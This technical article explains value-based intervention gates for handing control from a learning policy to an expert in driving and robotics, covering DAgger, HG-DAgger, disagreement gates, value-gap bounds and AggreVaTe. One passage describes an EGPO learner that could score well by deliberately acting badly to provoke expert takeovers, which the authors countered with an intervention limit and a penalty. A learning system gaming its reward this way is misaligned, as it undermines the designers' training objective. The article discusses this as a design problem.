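# Value-based intervention: using an expert's value estimates to decide when a learner should hand over control

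## Why would a learner hand control to an expert?

Value-based intervention is a rule for sharing control between a learner and an expert. At every step of a task, the rule compares the reward the expert could expect by acting from then on with the reward it could expect if the learner chose the next action and the expert acted after that. If the learner's action would lower the expected reward by more than a set amount, the expert takes over. Otherwise the learner acts. The idea comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. The learner is usually a neural network in training. The expert may be a person or a finished program, and some experts are mediocre, since the word describes only a role.

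Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare the arrangement to a driving lesson, with a student at the wheel and an instructor ready to take over. Put that lesson on a road with two lanes running the same way and a slow lorry ahead. The *state*, written s, is everything about the moment that bears on what happens next: the car's position, speed and heading, the distance to the lorry, the traffic in the other lane. An *action*, a, is a steering angle together with a speed. A *policy* is a way of choosing actions in every state, and may give each action a probability; π_L is the learner's policy and π_E the expert's. After each action comes a *reward*, say +1 for a step of steady progress and −100 for a collision. The *return* adds up the rewards from some point on, usually counting later ones for less:

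r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as a collision now.

The value function V_E(s) is the expected return if the expert drives from state s onward. Q_E(s,a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a, whoever proposed it, and the expert drives from then on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines both functions for any policy and calls Q minus V the "advantage".

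Suppose V_E is 80 behind the lorry. The learner proposes a line twenty centimetres to the left of the one the instructor would take, with a Q_E of 79.8. A moment later, with V_E still at 80, it proposes to pull out into the path of a faster car, with a Q_E of −60. The value gap, V_E − Q_E, is 0.2 for the first proposal and 140 for the second. A value-based gate lets the learner act when the gap is within a threshold ε.

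### Copying, and how it goes wrong

Even when the expert drives well, the learner usually needs to drive because the expert is expensive or will not be there later. The simplest way to pass on the skill is behaviour cloning, which means recording the expert and training the learner to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. Engineers used this method in the 1980s to teach cars to keep to their lane (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, *HG-DAgger*, 2018).

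The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. A good instructor never drifts onto the verge, so the recordings don't show how to get back on the road. When the learner drifts a little, it sees a view of the road that isn't in the data, so it steers worse and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how far a learner's total cost can exceed the expert's. If a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability e on states the expert visits, the excess can be as much as T²e. It can grow with the square of T because a first mistake at step t can raise the cost of all T − t remaining steps, and that mistake may come at any step. Summing e(T − t) over all steps gives about eT²/2, which has the same order of growth.

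In their kart-racing experiment, a lap took about 1,000 steering decisions. A learner with an error rate of one in a thousand would make about one mistake per lap if its mistakes were isolated, but the bound allows it to be wrong at every step of the lap. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because good laps are so similar to one another.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that this quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier analyses scored mistakes. If training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, and the same policy is used at every time step, then the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and querying the expert interactively cannot improve on that without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated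 walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying worse.

Errors can be worse than the original bound suggests when actions vary continuously, as they do for steering wheels and robot arms. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in this setting, a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. More elaborate policies can avoid this, including those that commit to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking. Nearly all leading robot policies now use action chunking, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). The paper confirms that chunking reduces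 compounding error, but also finds that predicting a single action from a slightly old observation often works as well.

So quadratic growth is a worst case for one training method. Demonstrations cannot teach a learner to recover from mistakes they never contain, which is a narrower but still strong practical reason to keep an expert available. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) adds a second reason: querying the expert on states the learner itself reaches helps when the expert's feedback is noisy.

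Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The expert acts first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reaches. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new learner on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can also take control at each step with probability β, which shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

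After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger put the learner in that position and recorded the action the expert would take there, and the learner got unstuck.

The guarantee improves from T²e to roughly uTe, with e now measured on states the learner visits. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This is the largest value gap, and it was already in the mathematics of 2010, although nobody was yet using it to decide who should be in control. If the expert can correct most mistakes within a few steps, u is small and the bound is linear in T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is as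 large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, object that the favourable case requires every wrong action to add little to the total cost, which is not true of risky tasks.

DAgger is old but still used. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used it to train software-engineering agents, with a stronger language model taking over on randomly chosen turns, less often as training went on. Their agent with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8 per cent of a standard set of coding problems, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best rival training method.

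### Taking the wheel

DAgger needs an expert that can name the right action in any state, as *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) notes. This is easy for a program but hard for a person. For example, a person might have to watch a video of someone else's drive and turn a disconnected steering wheel to show what they would have done. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. Without that response, their labels get worse.

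Switching control at random restores some feedback, but the car then responds to the steering wheel at one moment and not the next. This feels to the driver like a delay in the steering, and drivers respond to delay by overcorrecting. Kelly and colleagues point to aviation, where a pilot's corrections can make an aircraft oscillate. They also note that two policies that are each stable alone can become unstable when control alternates between them. Random switching also puts a half-trained learner in control of a real car.

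Their alternative, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), gives the human full control for as long as they want it. The learner drives until the human sees it entering a dangerous situation. The human then turns the wheel to take over, drives back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. The policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle in about a kilometre of driving. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle over a similar distance. HG-DAgger's policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weak with so few events, but their larger simulated trials also favoured HG-DAgger.

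Later work supports the practical argument for handing over control. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) call labelling after the fact "unnatural" in driving and robotics. Takeover is now common practice in robot training. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), an operator watches a robot fold clothes and takes over when it becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a similar routine for desktop manipulation.

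Takeover also has drawbacks. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) warns that a long stretch of expert control can carry the robot far from the states the learner would reach by itself, which loses some of DAgger's benefit. The larger drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots learning together. The developers used human takeovers to prepare the first policies, then stopped relying on takeovers because the supply of watchful operators does not grow with the number of robots. Kelly and colleagues also say that their method does not suit tasks where a person cannot recognise danger and react in time.

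### What should trigger a handover?

Unless a person watches continuously, something else must decide at each step whether the learner or the expert acts. The rule for making this decision is called the gate. DAgger uses the simplest gate, a coin flip that ignores the situation, while HG-DAgger relies on a person's judgement.

A third kind relies on the learner's uncertainty. In EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the learner consists of several neural networks trained on the same task. The learner keeps control when the networks propose similar actions and hands over to the expert when their proposals differ too much. Kelly and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement helps predict collisions. They derived a disagreement threshold from human takeovers, then started simulated drives from states on either side of it. Collisions were twelve times rarer in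 drives that started on the side where the networks agreed.

But scatter measures how familiar a situation is, and familiar situations can be dangerous. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two errors in a driving simulator. In the first, the car in front suddenly turns right and a human supervisor would step in, but the scatter is not especially high. In the second, the gate requests help even though the learner is handling a curve correctly.

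The fourth kind compares the learner's action with the expert's. An action-disagreement gate hands over control whenever the two differ by more than a set amount, whatever the consequences would be. Peng and colleagues built one into their method of 2021, Expert Guided Policy Optimization or EGPO. Their expert is a trained policy that assigns a probability to every possible action, so the gate can look up how likely the expert would have been to do what the learner proposes:

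hand over if π_E(a_L | s) < η

where a_L is the learner's action and η a fixed cutoff. Other versions measure the distance between the two actions directly, or turn the comparison round and check how likely the learner would be to choose what the expert chooses.

EGPO's learner trains by reinforcement learning on both its own driving and the expert's. Because it still collects reward while the expert drives, it can score well by acting badly enough to keep provoking takeovers. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues limited the number of interventions and added a penalty that rises when the learner exceeds the limit. They also assumed that the expert performs well. Disagreement is a sensible reason to intervene only under that assumption, because departing from an expert who is nearly always right at least suggests a mistake.

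Even then, the alarm measures how unusual an action would be for the expert, not how dangerous it is. Suppose the expert's steering varies around its preferred angle by the same amount everywhere. A departure of four degrees is then equally improbable on an empty road and right beside a lorry, so the gate must treat the two alike. A cutoff strict enough to catch a fatal swerve beside the lorry will also keep interrupting harmless driving on the empty road, and loosening it to avoid those interruptions lets the swerve through. An expert that steers more precisely in tight places would partly fix this, but only as far as its precision matches the danger.

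The problem is worse when the expert is cautious. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that tries to overtake a slow vehicle when the expert would stay behind it. Because their actions differ, the gate hands control to the expert, and the car stays behind. This happens at every step, so the car never overtakes, even if overtaking would have been safe and quick.

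Xue and colleagues compared values instead of actions, so the learner may differ from the expert by any amount as long as the expected loss stays small. Ross and Bagnell had already used an expert's values in training in 2014 with AggreVaTe, a successor to DAgger, but in 2023 three separate lines of work applied the value gap to handover. Besides Xue and colleagues, Liu and colleagues derived a gate of this kind by working out what a good teacher should do, and Luo and colleagues used one to simulate when human supervisors step in.

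A gate based on values raises more questions than one based on a coin flip or a measure of distance. How do the expert's estimates determine the decision at each step, and what do they guarantee about the whole drive? What must the expert supply, given that a driving instructor has no table of Q_E? And what happens when the expert is flawed, so that its values predict the results of its own flawed driving?

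## How do the expert's values decide who acts?

The gate of Xue and colleagues hands control to the expert when

V_E(s) − Σₐ π_L(a | s) Q_E(s,a) > ε

The sum is the average of Q_E over the learner's possible actions in state s, weighted by their probabilities. The left-hand side is therefore the average value gap under the learner's policy in that state. The threshold ε is an amount of return, in the same units as the reward.

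At each step, the learner and the expert both observe the state s and propose an action. Averaging Q_E over the expert's action probabilities gives V_E(s), and averaging it over the learner's gives the sum above. The gate subtracts the learner's average from V_E(s). If the gap is above ε, the gate sends the expert's action to the car; otherwise it sends the learner's. The car moves, a reward arrives, and the process repeats in the next state. The gate's choice does not depend on who drove last, so an intervention lasts only while the gap stays above ε, which may be a single step.

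Suppose the car is behind another vehicle, the expert would always follow it, and ε is 1. Q_E is 10 for following, 9.5 for slowing down and 4 for swerving. Since the expert always follows, V_E is 10.

| Learner's proposal | Q_E | Value gap | Value gate | Disagreement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 10 | 0 | learner acts | learner acts |
| Slow down | 9.5 | 0.5 | learner acts | expert takes over |
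| Swerve | 4 | 6 | expert takes over | expert takes over |

The disagreement gate blocks slowing down because the expert never slows down here. The expert's probAbilities of slowing down and swerving are both zero, so no cutoff can allow one and block the other.

Disagreement gates are still in use. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026) describes one for training a language model. A stronger model takes over at a paragraph boundary once the disagreement passes a threshold, and it writes more paragraphs when the disagreement is larger. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the threshold with a probability of takeover that rises smoothly with the estimated difference, so a small estimation error does not abruptly change who is in control. However, this probability still does not depend on how much harm the proposed action would do.

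### Judging the policy or the proposed action

The table treats the learner as if it had settled on one action. A learner in training usually keeps some randomness, because it has to try things in order to improve. Let it follow with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1. Its average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

which leaves a gap of 0.6. That is below the threshold, so the learner keeps control, and one time in ten it swerves at a cost of 6.

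This happens because the rule judges the learner's whole policy in the state. The alternative is to let the learner draw an action first, and to judge only that action, a_L:

hand over if V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a_L) > ε

An action-level gate of this kind lets the learner follow and stops every swerve. It can also intervene less often than the policy-level gate, which in this example hands over control once the probability of swerving exceeds one in six. If the learner swerves with probability 0.2, its average falls to 8.8 and the gap rises to 1.2. The policy-level gate then hands over on every visit to this state, including the four in five on which the learner would have followed. The action-level gate intervenes only on the one visit in five when the learner would have swerved. For a learner that always makes the same choice in the same state, the two gates are identical.

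Xue and colleagues use the policy-level form. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses the action-level form, with the risk of an accident in place of reward. The program draws an action from the learner and estimates how much more dangerous it is than handing over to a backup policy immediately. If the added risk is within a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program draws a replacement from the backup policy. The replacement can be the same action the program just rejected, if the backup policy sometimes chooses it.

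Some gates that do not use values also test individual actions. The disagreement gate of Peng and colleagues checks the sampled action. So does the gate for language-model agents in *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which measures the stronger model's confidence in the action the weaker model has just proposed.

When one bad action can be disastrous, testing the action is clearly better than testing the policy, provided the gate can inspect the action before the car moves. The policy-level test is adequate when only average return matters.

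### From one step to the whole drive

The value gap prices one action on the assumption that the expert drives afterwards. Under a gate, though, the learner may well act again at the next step, and at the one after that. A result known as the performance difference lemma connects the one-step gaps to the return of the whole drive. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start of the task. For the mixed policy and the expert, the lemma is

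J(π_mix) − J(π_E) = 𝔼 [ Σₜ γᵗ ( Q_E(sₜ,aₜ) − V_E(sₜ) ) ]

where 𝔼 is the average over drives in which the mixed policy is in control. The states are the ones that the mixed policy reaches, while the values are the expert's.

Suppose V_E is 10 at the start of a short drive and γ is 0.9. The learner acts at the first step with a gap of 0.5 and at the second with a gap of 0.3, and the expert drives from then on. The expected return is 10 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 9.23. The second gap is measured from V_E in the state the car reaches after the first action, so it doesn't include the first gap.

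The proof takes a few lines, and *Reinforcement Learning* sets them out in this form. By definition, Q_E(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected reward at step t plus γ times the expected V_E of the next state. Each bracket in the sum is therefore, on average,

rₜ + γV_E(sₜ₊₁) − V_E(sₜ)

In the discounted sum of these terms, every V_E after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward of the mixed policy minus V_E at the start, which is the left-hand side of the lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interprets the result as a kind of credit assignment, since it splits a difference in total return into the contributions of single decisions.

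Now add the gate. At a step where the expert acts, the average of Q_E over the expert's actions is V_E, so the bracket averages zero. At a step where the learner acts, the gate has already established that the gap is at most ε, so the bracket averages −ε or better. Adding up the steps gives

J(π_mix) ≥ J(π_E) − ε · P(learner acts) / (1−γ)

Here P(learner acts) is the share of steps on which the learner has control, with later steps discounted in the same way as later rewards. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is roughly the number of steps that matter.

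The same derivation and formula apply to an action-level gate, but the actual losses under the two gates can be quite different. If every state offered the choices in the example above, the learner that swerves one time in ten would lose 0.6 per step under the policy-level gate, or 6 in total with γ = 0.9, and nothing under the action-level gate. The guarantee allows a loss of 10 under the policy-level gate and 9 under the action-level gate, where the learner acts on only nine steps in ten. Because the guarantee limits only an average, it can hold whether the losses are small and steady or come from an occasional crash.

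The argument holds however good or bad the expert is. The lemma is an equality, so a learner's action that scores above V_E raises the return of the mixed policy. This can happen only with a suboptimal expert, since no action scores above V_E when the expert is optimal. If ε is zero, the mixed policy always does at least as well as the expert. Wagener and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a gate with a zero threshold makes the learner at least as safe as its backup policy.

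The lemma also works in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues start from the learner's own return and add the expected gain from each action the expert replaces, using values that assume the learner acts from then on. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, uses this kind of gain to decide when to override a human player who may receive only one correction per game.

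Liu and colleagues' gate applies the same test, but their tasks have a fixed length H and no discounting. Their bound contains the threshold multiplied by H, the counterpart of ε/(1−γ), and a second term, δeH², where δ is the share of steps on which the gate hands over and e is the learner's remaining error rate in copying the recorded interventions. They need the second term because they bound the loss of the trained learner when it drives alone, while the guarantee derived above covers only the mixed policy, in which the expert can still take over.

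### Which intervention rate?

Xue and colleagues publish the guarantee as their Theorem 3.4:

J(π_mix) ≥ J(π_E) − (1−β)ε / (1−γ)

This matches the derivation if β is the unweighted share of steps on which the expert acts, because 1−β is then P(learner acts). However, the paper's only definition of β, given with the earlier Theorem 3.2, is the "expected intervention rate weighted by the policy discrepancy". Under that definition, a step counts more when the learner's and the expert's action probabilities differ more.

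The theorem is false with the weighted rate. Suppose that half of all steps fall on quiet road and half at junctions, regardless of the actions taken. The learner departs from the expert's choice with probability 0.1 on quiet road, where the gate leaves it in control, and with probability 0.9 at junctions, where the gate hands over to the expert. The expert drives half the time, but the weighted rate is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the weighted formula bounds the total loss at 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. But if each departure on quiet road loses 10 in value, the gap there is exactly 1, so the gate still leaves the learner in control, and the true loss is 0.5 × 1/0.1 = 5.

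The problem is hard to see in the published proof because it comes from moving the factor 1−β outside an average, which is invalid when the size of the gap and the identity of the driver vary together. Replacing each of the learner's gaps with ε before taking the average repairs the proof and gives the plain rate. Xue and colleagues leave out 1−β when they restate the theorem in their appendix. That version permits a loss of ε/(1−γ) and is weaker, but it is correct under either definition.

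### When the guarantee is empty

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the permitted loss can be as high as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the car-following example, that equals the expert's entire value.

This can actually happen. Suppose every state on a road is alike, following earns 1 per step and standing still earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Standing still for one step and then following is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gap is 1, which does not exceed ε, so the learner keeps control. The same calculation applies at every step, so a learner that never moves never triggers a handover and earns nothing. Each gap covers only one lost step because Q_E is calculated as if the expert will act from the next step onward.

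So the bound is exact here, and nobody could improve it without further assumptions. It is also uninformative, because no policy on this road could earn less than zero. When rewards cannot be negative and the learner does nearly all the driving, the guarantee is informative only if ε is smaller than the expert's average reward per step, which is 1 on this road. Setting ε to 0.1 would reduce the permitted loss to 1 and guarantee a return of at least 9.

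It is unclear whether the published experiments fall on the right side of this line. Xue and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and ε to 1.2 in their driving simulator, which permits a loss of up to 120. They kept interventions below 5 per cent of steps, so accounting for the learner's share of the driving barely reduces that figure. The expert that Peng and colleagues trained in the same simulator collected a reward of about 392 per drive, and discounting would lower that number. A loss of 120 would therefore be a large part of what a competent driver collects. The theorem doesn't settle whether the method works with these settings, so that has to be judged from the experiments.

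### Comparing the bounds for values and disagreement

A disagreement gate can have a guarantee too, but the proof needs an extra step. Suppose the gate lets the learner act only where at most a fraction d of its probability lies on different actions from the expert's. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no single action can change the return by more than 1/(1−γ). The value gap is then at most d/(1−γ), and using this in place of ε gives

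J(π_mix) ≥ J(π_E) − d · P(learner acts) / (1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps. The other is the most that one action could reduce the value, which the proof has to assume because the gate does not measure it. Liu and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for tasks of fixed length, in which the value gap is at most the disagreement times the number of steps remaining.

Theorem 3.3 of Xue and colleagues has the same 1/(1−γ)² for a gate that sets a cutoff on the average log-probability the learner gives to the expert's actions. The theorem appears to contain a misprint and a sign error, neither of which changes the dependence on γ. It places the expert's return between that same return plus a term and minus that term, which is trivially true. Their proof shows that the middle quantity should be J(π_mix). The bound also contains √(H−ε), where H is the entropy of the expert's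 policy (how widely it spreads its choices), but the gate's condition leads to √(−H−ε). With the sign corrected, a more random expert narrows the bound, contrary to their remark that it widens it. Peng and colleagues' bound on accident risk under their own disagreement gate also includes a 1/(1−γ)² term.

With γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 and 10,000. Xue and colleagues conclude that intervention by value has the better guarantee in theory, and the larger factor reflects a real weakness of intervention by disagreement. Suppose following earns 1 per step, so that V_E is 100, and at every step the learner has a 1 per cent chance of steering into a ditch, after which it earns nothing more. A disagreement gate with d = 0.01 allows this risk at every step, and the expected return falls to about 50. The same gate would treat a 1 per cent chance of a harmless change of speed the same way. The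 risk of the ditch creates a value gap of 0.99 at each step, so a value gate with ε = 0.1 would hand over immediately.

Still, the comparison of bounds proves less than it seems to, because the two thresholds are in different units. Xue and colleagues write ε in both theorems, but it is a log-probability in one and an amount of return in the other. If the value threshold is set at 10 per cent of V_E, it grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) as the horizon lengthens, and the value bound then becomes quadratic too. Tightening d to ε(1−γ) gives the disagreement gate the same guarantee as the value gate, but with more interruptions.

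Both results are also upper bounds on the loss, so the actual loss can be small even when the bound is large. Peng and colleagues trained a learner under their disagreement gate with a strong expert, and it then completed 85 per cent of test drives on its own, against 86 per cent for the expert. The upper bound in Theorem 3.3 has the same limitation. With γ = 0.99 it can lie far above any return the car could achieve, and then it doesn't support Xue and colleagues' claim that a disagreement gate ties the mixed policy to a mediocre expert. Their example of the car that never gets to overtake supports the claim better.

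The value bound assumes that the gate uses the exact Q_E, whereas a disagreement gate needs only the expert's action probabilities. If the estimated gap can be too low by up to 0.5, the guarantee weakens as much as it would if ε were 0.5 higher.

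## What must the expert be able to supply?

One way to measure how an action changes an expert's prospects is to take the action, let the expert finish the task and add up the result. Ross and Bagnell (2014) built the training method AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) on this idea in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. It addresses a weakness of DAgger, which treats every departure from the expert as equally bad. In their example, a car is driving on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. A learner trained only to agree with the expert could therefore do well by that measure if it drove off the cliff at once.

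AggreVaTe collects each training example in four steps:

1. The current learner drives from the start up to a randomly chosen step t.
2. At step t the program tries some action a, which it may pick at random.
3. The expert takes over and drives to the end.
4. The program adds up the cost from step t onward and stores it with the state, the time and the action.

The stored number is one sample of the expert's Q_E(s,a), measured as a cost instead of a reward. After a batch of runs, the program trains a new learner on all the examples so far to pick actions with a low expected cost, then repeats the cycle. A simple way to train the learner is to fit a model that predicts the cost of each action and let the learner choose the action with the lowest prediction.

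Theorem 2.1 of the paper bounds how much worse than the expert the result can be. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a run of T steps under policy π, so that lower is better. After N rounds, the best learner π̂ satisfies

C(π̂) ≤ C(π_E) + T(e_class + e_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN))

An action's excess cost is the expert's expected cost after that action minus the lowest expected cost available in that state. The term e_class is the smallest average excess cost that any single policy of the learner's type could achieve over the states reached in training, so it reflects what the learner can represent. The term e_regret is how much worse the actual sequence of learners did, on average, than that policy, and suitable training algorithms drive it to zero. The last term covers the option of letting the expert make some of the decisions before step t. Q_max is the highest cost the expert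 can incur, α sets how fast this help decreases over the rounds, and the term vanishes as N grows. Only T × e_class then remains, so if a run lasts 100 steps and e_class is 0.02, the learner's cost is at most 2 higher than the expert's. DAgger's bound, by comparison, assigns every mistake the cost of the worst one.

AggreVaTe hands control to the expert at a random step, regardless of how well the learner is driving, to measure a value that will train the learner. A value gate uses the value to decide whether to hand over control, so the value must be available before the handover.

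### Does the expert have to be optimal?

Neither the AggreVaTe paper nor the paper on its successor, AggreVaTeD, fits the description that Xue and colleagues give. They say that both methods assume an optimal expert and use optimal values to guide the expert's interventions.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't require the expert to be good or optimal, although they motivate their method by supposing that the expert is good and that the learner could become about as good. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma and replaces V_E(s) with the lowest Q in that state. This is valid for any expert because V_E is an average of Q over the expert's actions, and an average cannot be below the minimum. When the expert is suboptimal, the replacement only discards some of the learner's possible advantage. The analysis of AggreVaTe in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*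 (2018) also allows the expert to be any policy.

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) introduced AggreVaTeD in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*. AggreVaTe retrains on all its stored data in every round, which becomes slow with large neural networks. AggreVaTeD instead adjusts the network a little after each batch of runs, making actions with a low expected cost more likely, and then discards the data. The expert can still make some of the decisions during the runs, at randomly chosen steps, but Sun and colleagues switched this off in the tests with discrete actions, so there the expert supplied only values and never acted in the simulator.

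Sun and colleagues say that their expert may not be optimal, although they often call it "near-optimal". In their experiments the best learner beat its expert by 25 per cent at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8 per cent at swinging up a two-link pendulum and by 5.4 per cent with a simulated walker. With a hopping robot, the best learner reached 97 per cent of the expert's score.

In one part, the paper does assume an optimal expert, to calculate how much faster a learner can improve with an expert's values than by trial and error. The example is a branching tree of left and right turns with an unknown cost at the end of each path. At each fork, an optimal expert's exact values show the learner which half of the remaining tree to ignore. A learner using trial and error has to sample the ends of the paths. If the expert's values are noisy, the learner can no longer discard half the tree after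 one query, because it might permanently discard the best path. It then needs repeated queries, but still learns much faster than by trial and error.

### What a value gate needs

A value gate doesn't need an optimal expert either, but it does need several other things, starting with a reward. Without a defined reward, there is no value to estimate. Xue and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their own method. Many experts can show what to do but can't score the alternatives. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can ask for the expert's action in any state they reach but never observe a reward, and note that it is unclear how such a learner could estimate the expert's values directly. Their algorithm, OVI, instead starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's, and trains the learner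 to do well even under the candidate that makes it look worst. This can produce a good learner without identifying the right candidate, so it doesn't give a gate the Q_E it needs.

The estimates also have to cover states and actions that the expert would avoid. An instructor who never pulls out in front of a faster car provides no direct evidence of what happens after doing so, but the gate has to evaluate that action when a learner proposes it.

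The expert's value estimates need a known scale so that a designer can choose a meaningful threshold. If the designer doubles every reward, every value gap doubles too, and the learner hands over control more often if ε stays the same. In Xue and colleagues' driving simulator, reaching the destination earns a bonus of 20, so their threshold of 1.2 equals 6 per cent of that bonus, a loss a designer can picture. If the scale of a network's output were unknown, the designer would have to guess at a threshold.

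A gate meant to prevent harm must also receive the learner's proposed action early enough to evaluate it before it takes effect. This is easy in a simulator, which can be paused. It is harder on a robot whose critic is a large model, and harder still when the learner commits to a chunk of several actions. The gate then has to evaluate the whole chunk, but Q_E(s,a) covers only a single action before the expert resumes control.

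Finally, the expert must be able to act well from the state in which it receives control, and the values must describe the expert who will actually take over. If a person needs two seconds to look up and grasp the wheel, values calculated for an instant takeover are too high in states that need a quick response, and the gate will hand over control too late. After such a delay, it may not hand over control at all. Suppose the car is already sliding towards the cliff and every action leads to a return of −100. V_E is −100 and so is Q_E for whatever the learner proposes, so the value gap is zero and the gate leaves the learner in control. A value gate responds only while the choice of action still affects the return, however bad the situation is, so it has to catch the mistake that starts the slide.

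### Where the values come from

Expert rollouts, the method of AggreVaTe, give estimates without systematic error, but they require many runs because each run yields one number for one action. DAgger gets a label at every step of a run, and Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only for refinement. Measuring Q_E(s,a) is also a problem for a gate, because someone has to carry out the action that the gate might block. A simulator can try the action in a copy of the current state, which isn't possible on a real road.

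Even in a simulator, estimating values from rollouts can take many runs because returns vary by chance. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 20 across runs. The gate uses the difference between two average returns, one with the expert acting at once and one with the learner acting first. With n independent runs for each, the standard deviation of that difference is 20√(2/n), so reducing it to 1 takes 800 runs of each kind for a single decision. Rollouts are therefore better suited to training a critic in advance than to running a gate directly.

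An expert trained by reinforcement learning often already has a critic. Liu and colleagues trained their driving expert with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and its critics together, and used one of those critics in their gate. This requires no extra training, and the critic benefits from having trained on the expert's early mistakes. However, Soft Actor-Critic rewards a policy for staying somewhat random, so its critic's value estimates normally include that bonus. The approach also doesn't work with a human expert, who has no such critic.

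If only the finished expert policy is available, a designer can run it and fit a new critic to the results. Xue and colleagues do this in a warm-up period, adding random noise to the expert's actions so that the car also visits places the expert would normally avoid. Their critic trains towards the target

r + γQ(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the expert's action there. However, their formula adds the noise to a′ as well. The critic therefore estimates the value of an expert with an unsteady hand, which will tend to make narrow gaps in traffic look worse than they are for the real one. They also train several critics and hand over when these disagree too much.

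Liu and colleagues also list existing datasets, human advice and hand-written rules as options. Datasets are useful if they include rewards and a good range of mistakes. Recordings of only the expert are much less useful. Viano and colleagues prove that even if the learner can represent the expert's value function, no method that relies only on such recordings can learn efficiently in general. The amount of data required must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies. Their theorem is about training a learner, not about gates, but gates face the same problem because recordings of good runs don't show the value of other actions. When no values are available, Liu and colleagues use their bound based on policy disagreement.

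### Progress models as a substitute

Robotics now has general-purpose models that estimate how far a task has progressed from a video of the robot and the task instruction. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses one of these, Robometer-4B, to decide when to call an expert. The model scores progress from 0 to 1 on every task, which gives a common scale without a hand-written reward.

The gate hands control to the expert when the progress scores show either of two patterns. One is a sudden setback, such as a dropped object, where progress has fallen almost without interruption over the last 75 steps and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak. The other is a stall, such as a gripper that keeps missing its target, where progress shows no upward trend over the last 225 steps. In both cases, the gate measures the trend by ranking the scores and correlating the ranks with time. The expert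 then finishes the run, and its actions go into the learner's training data.

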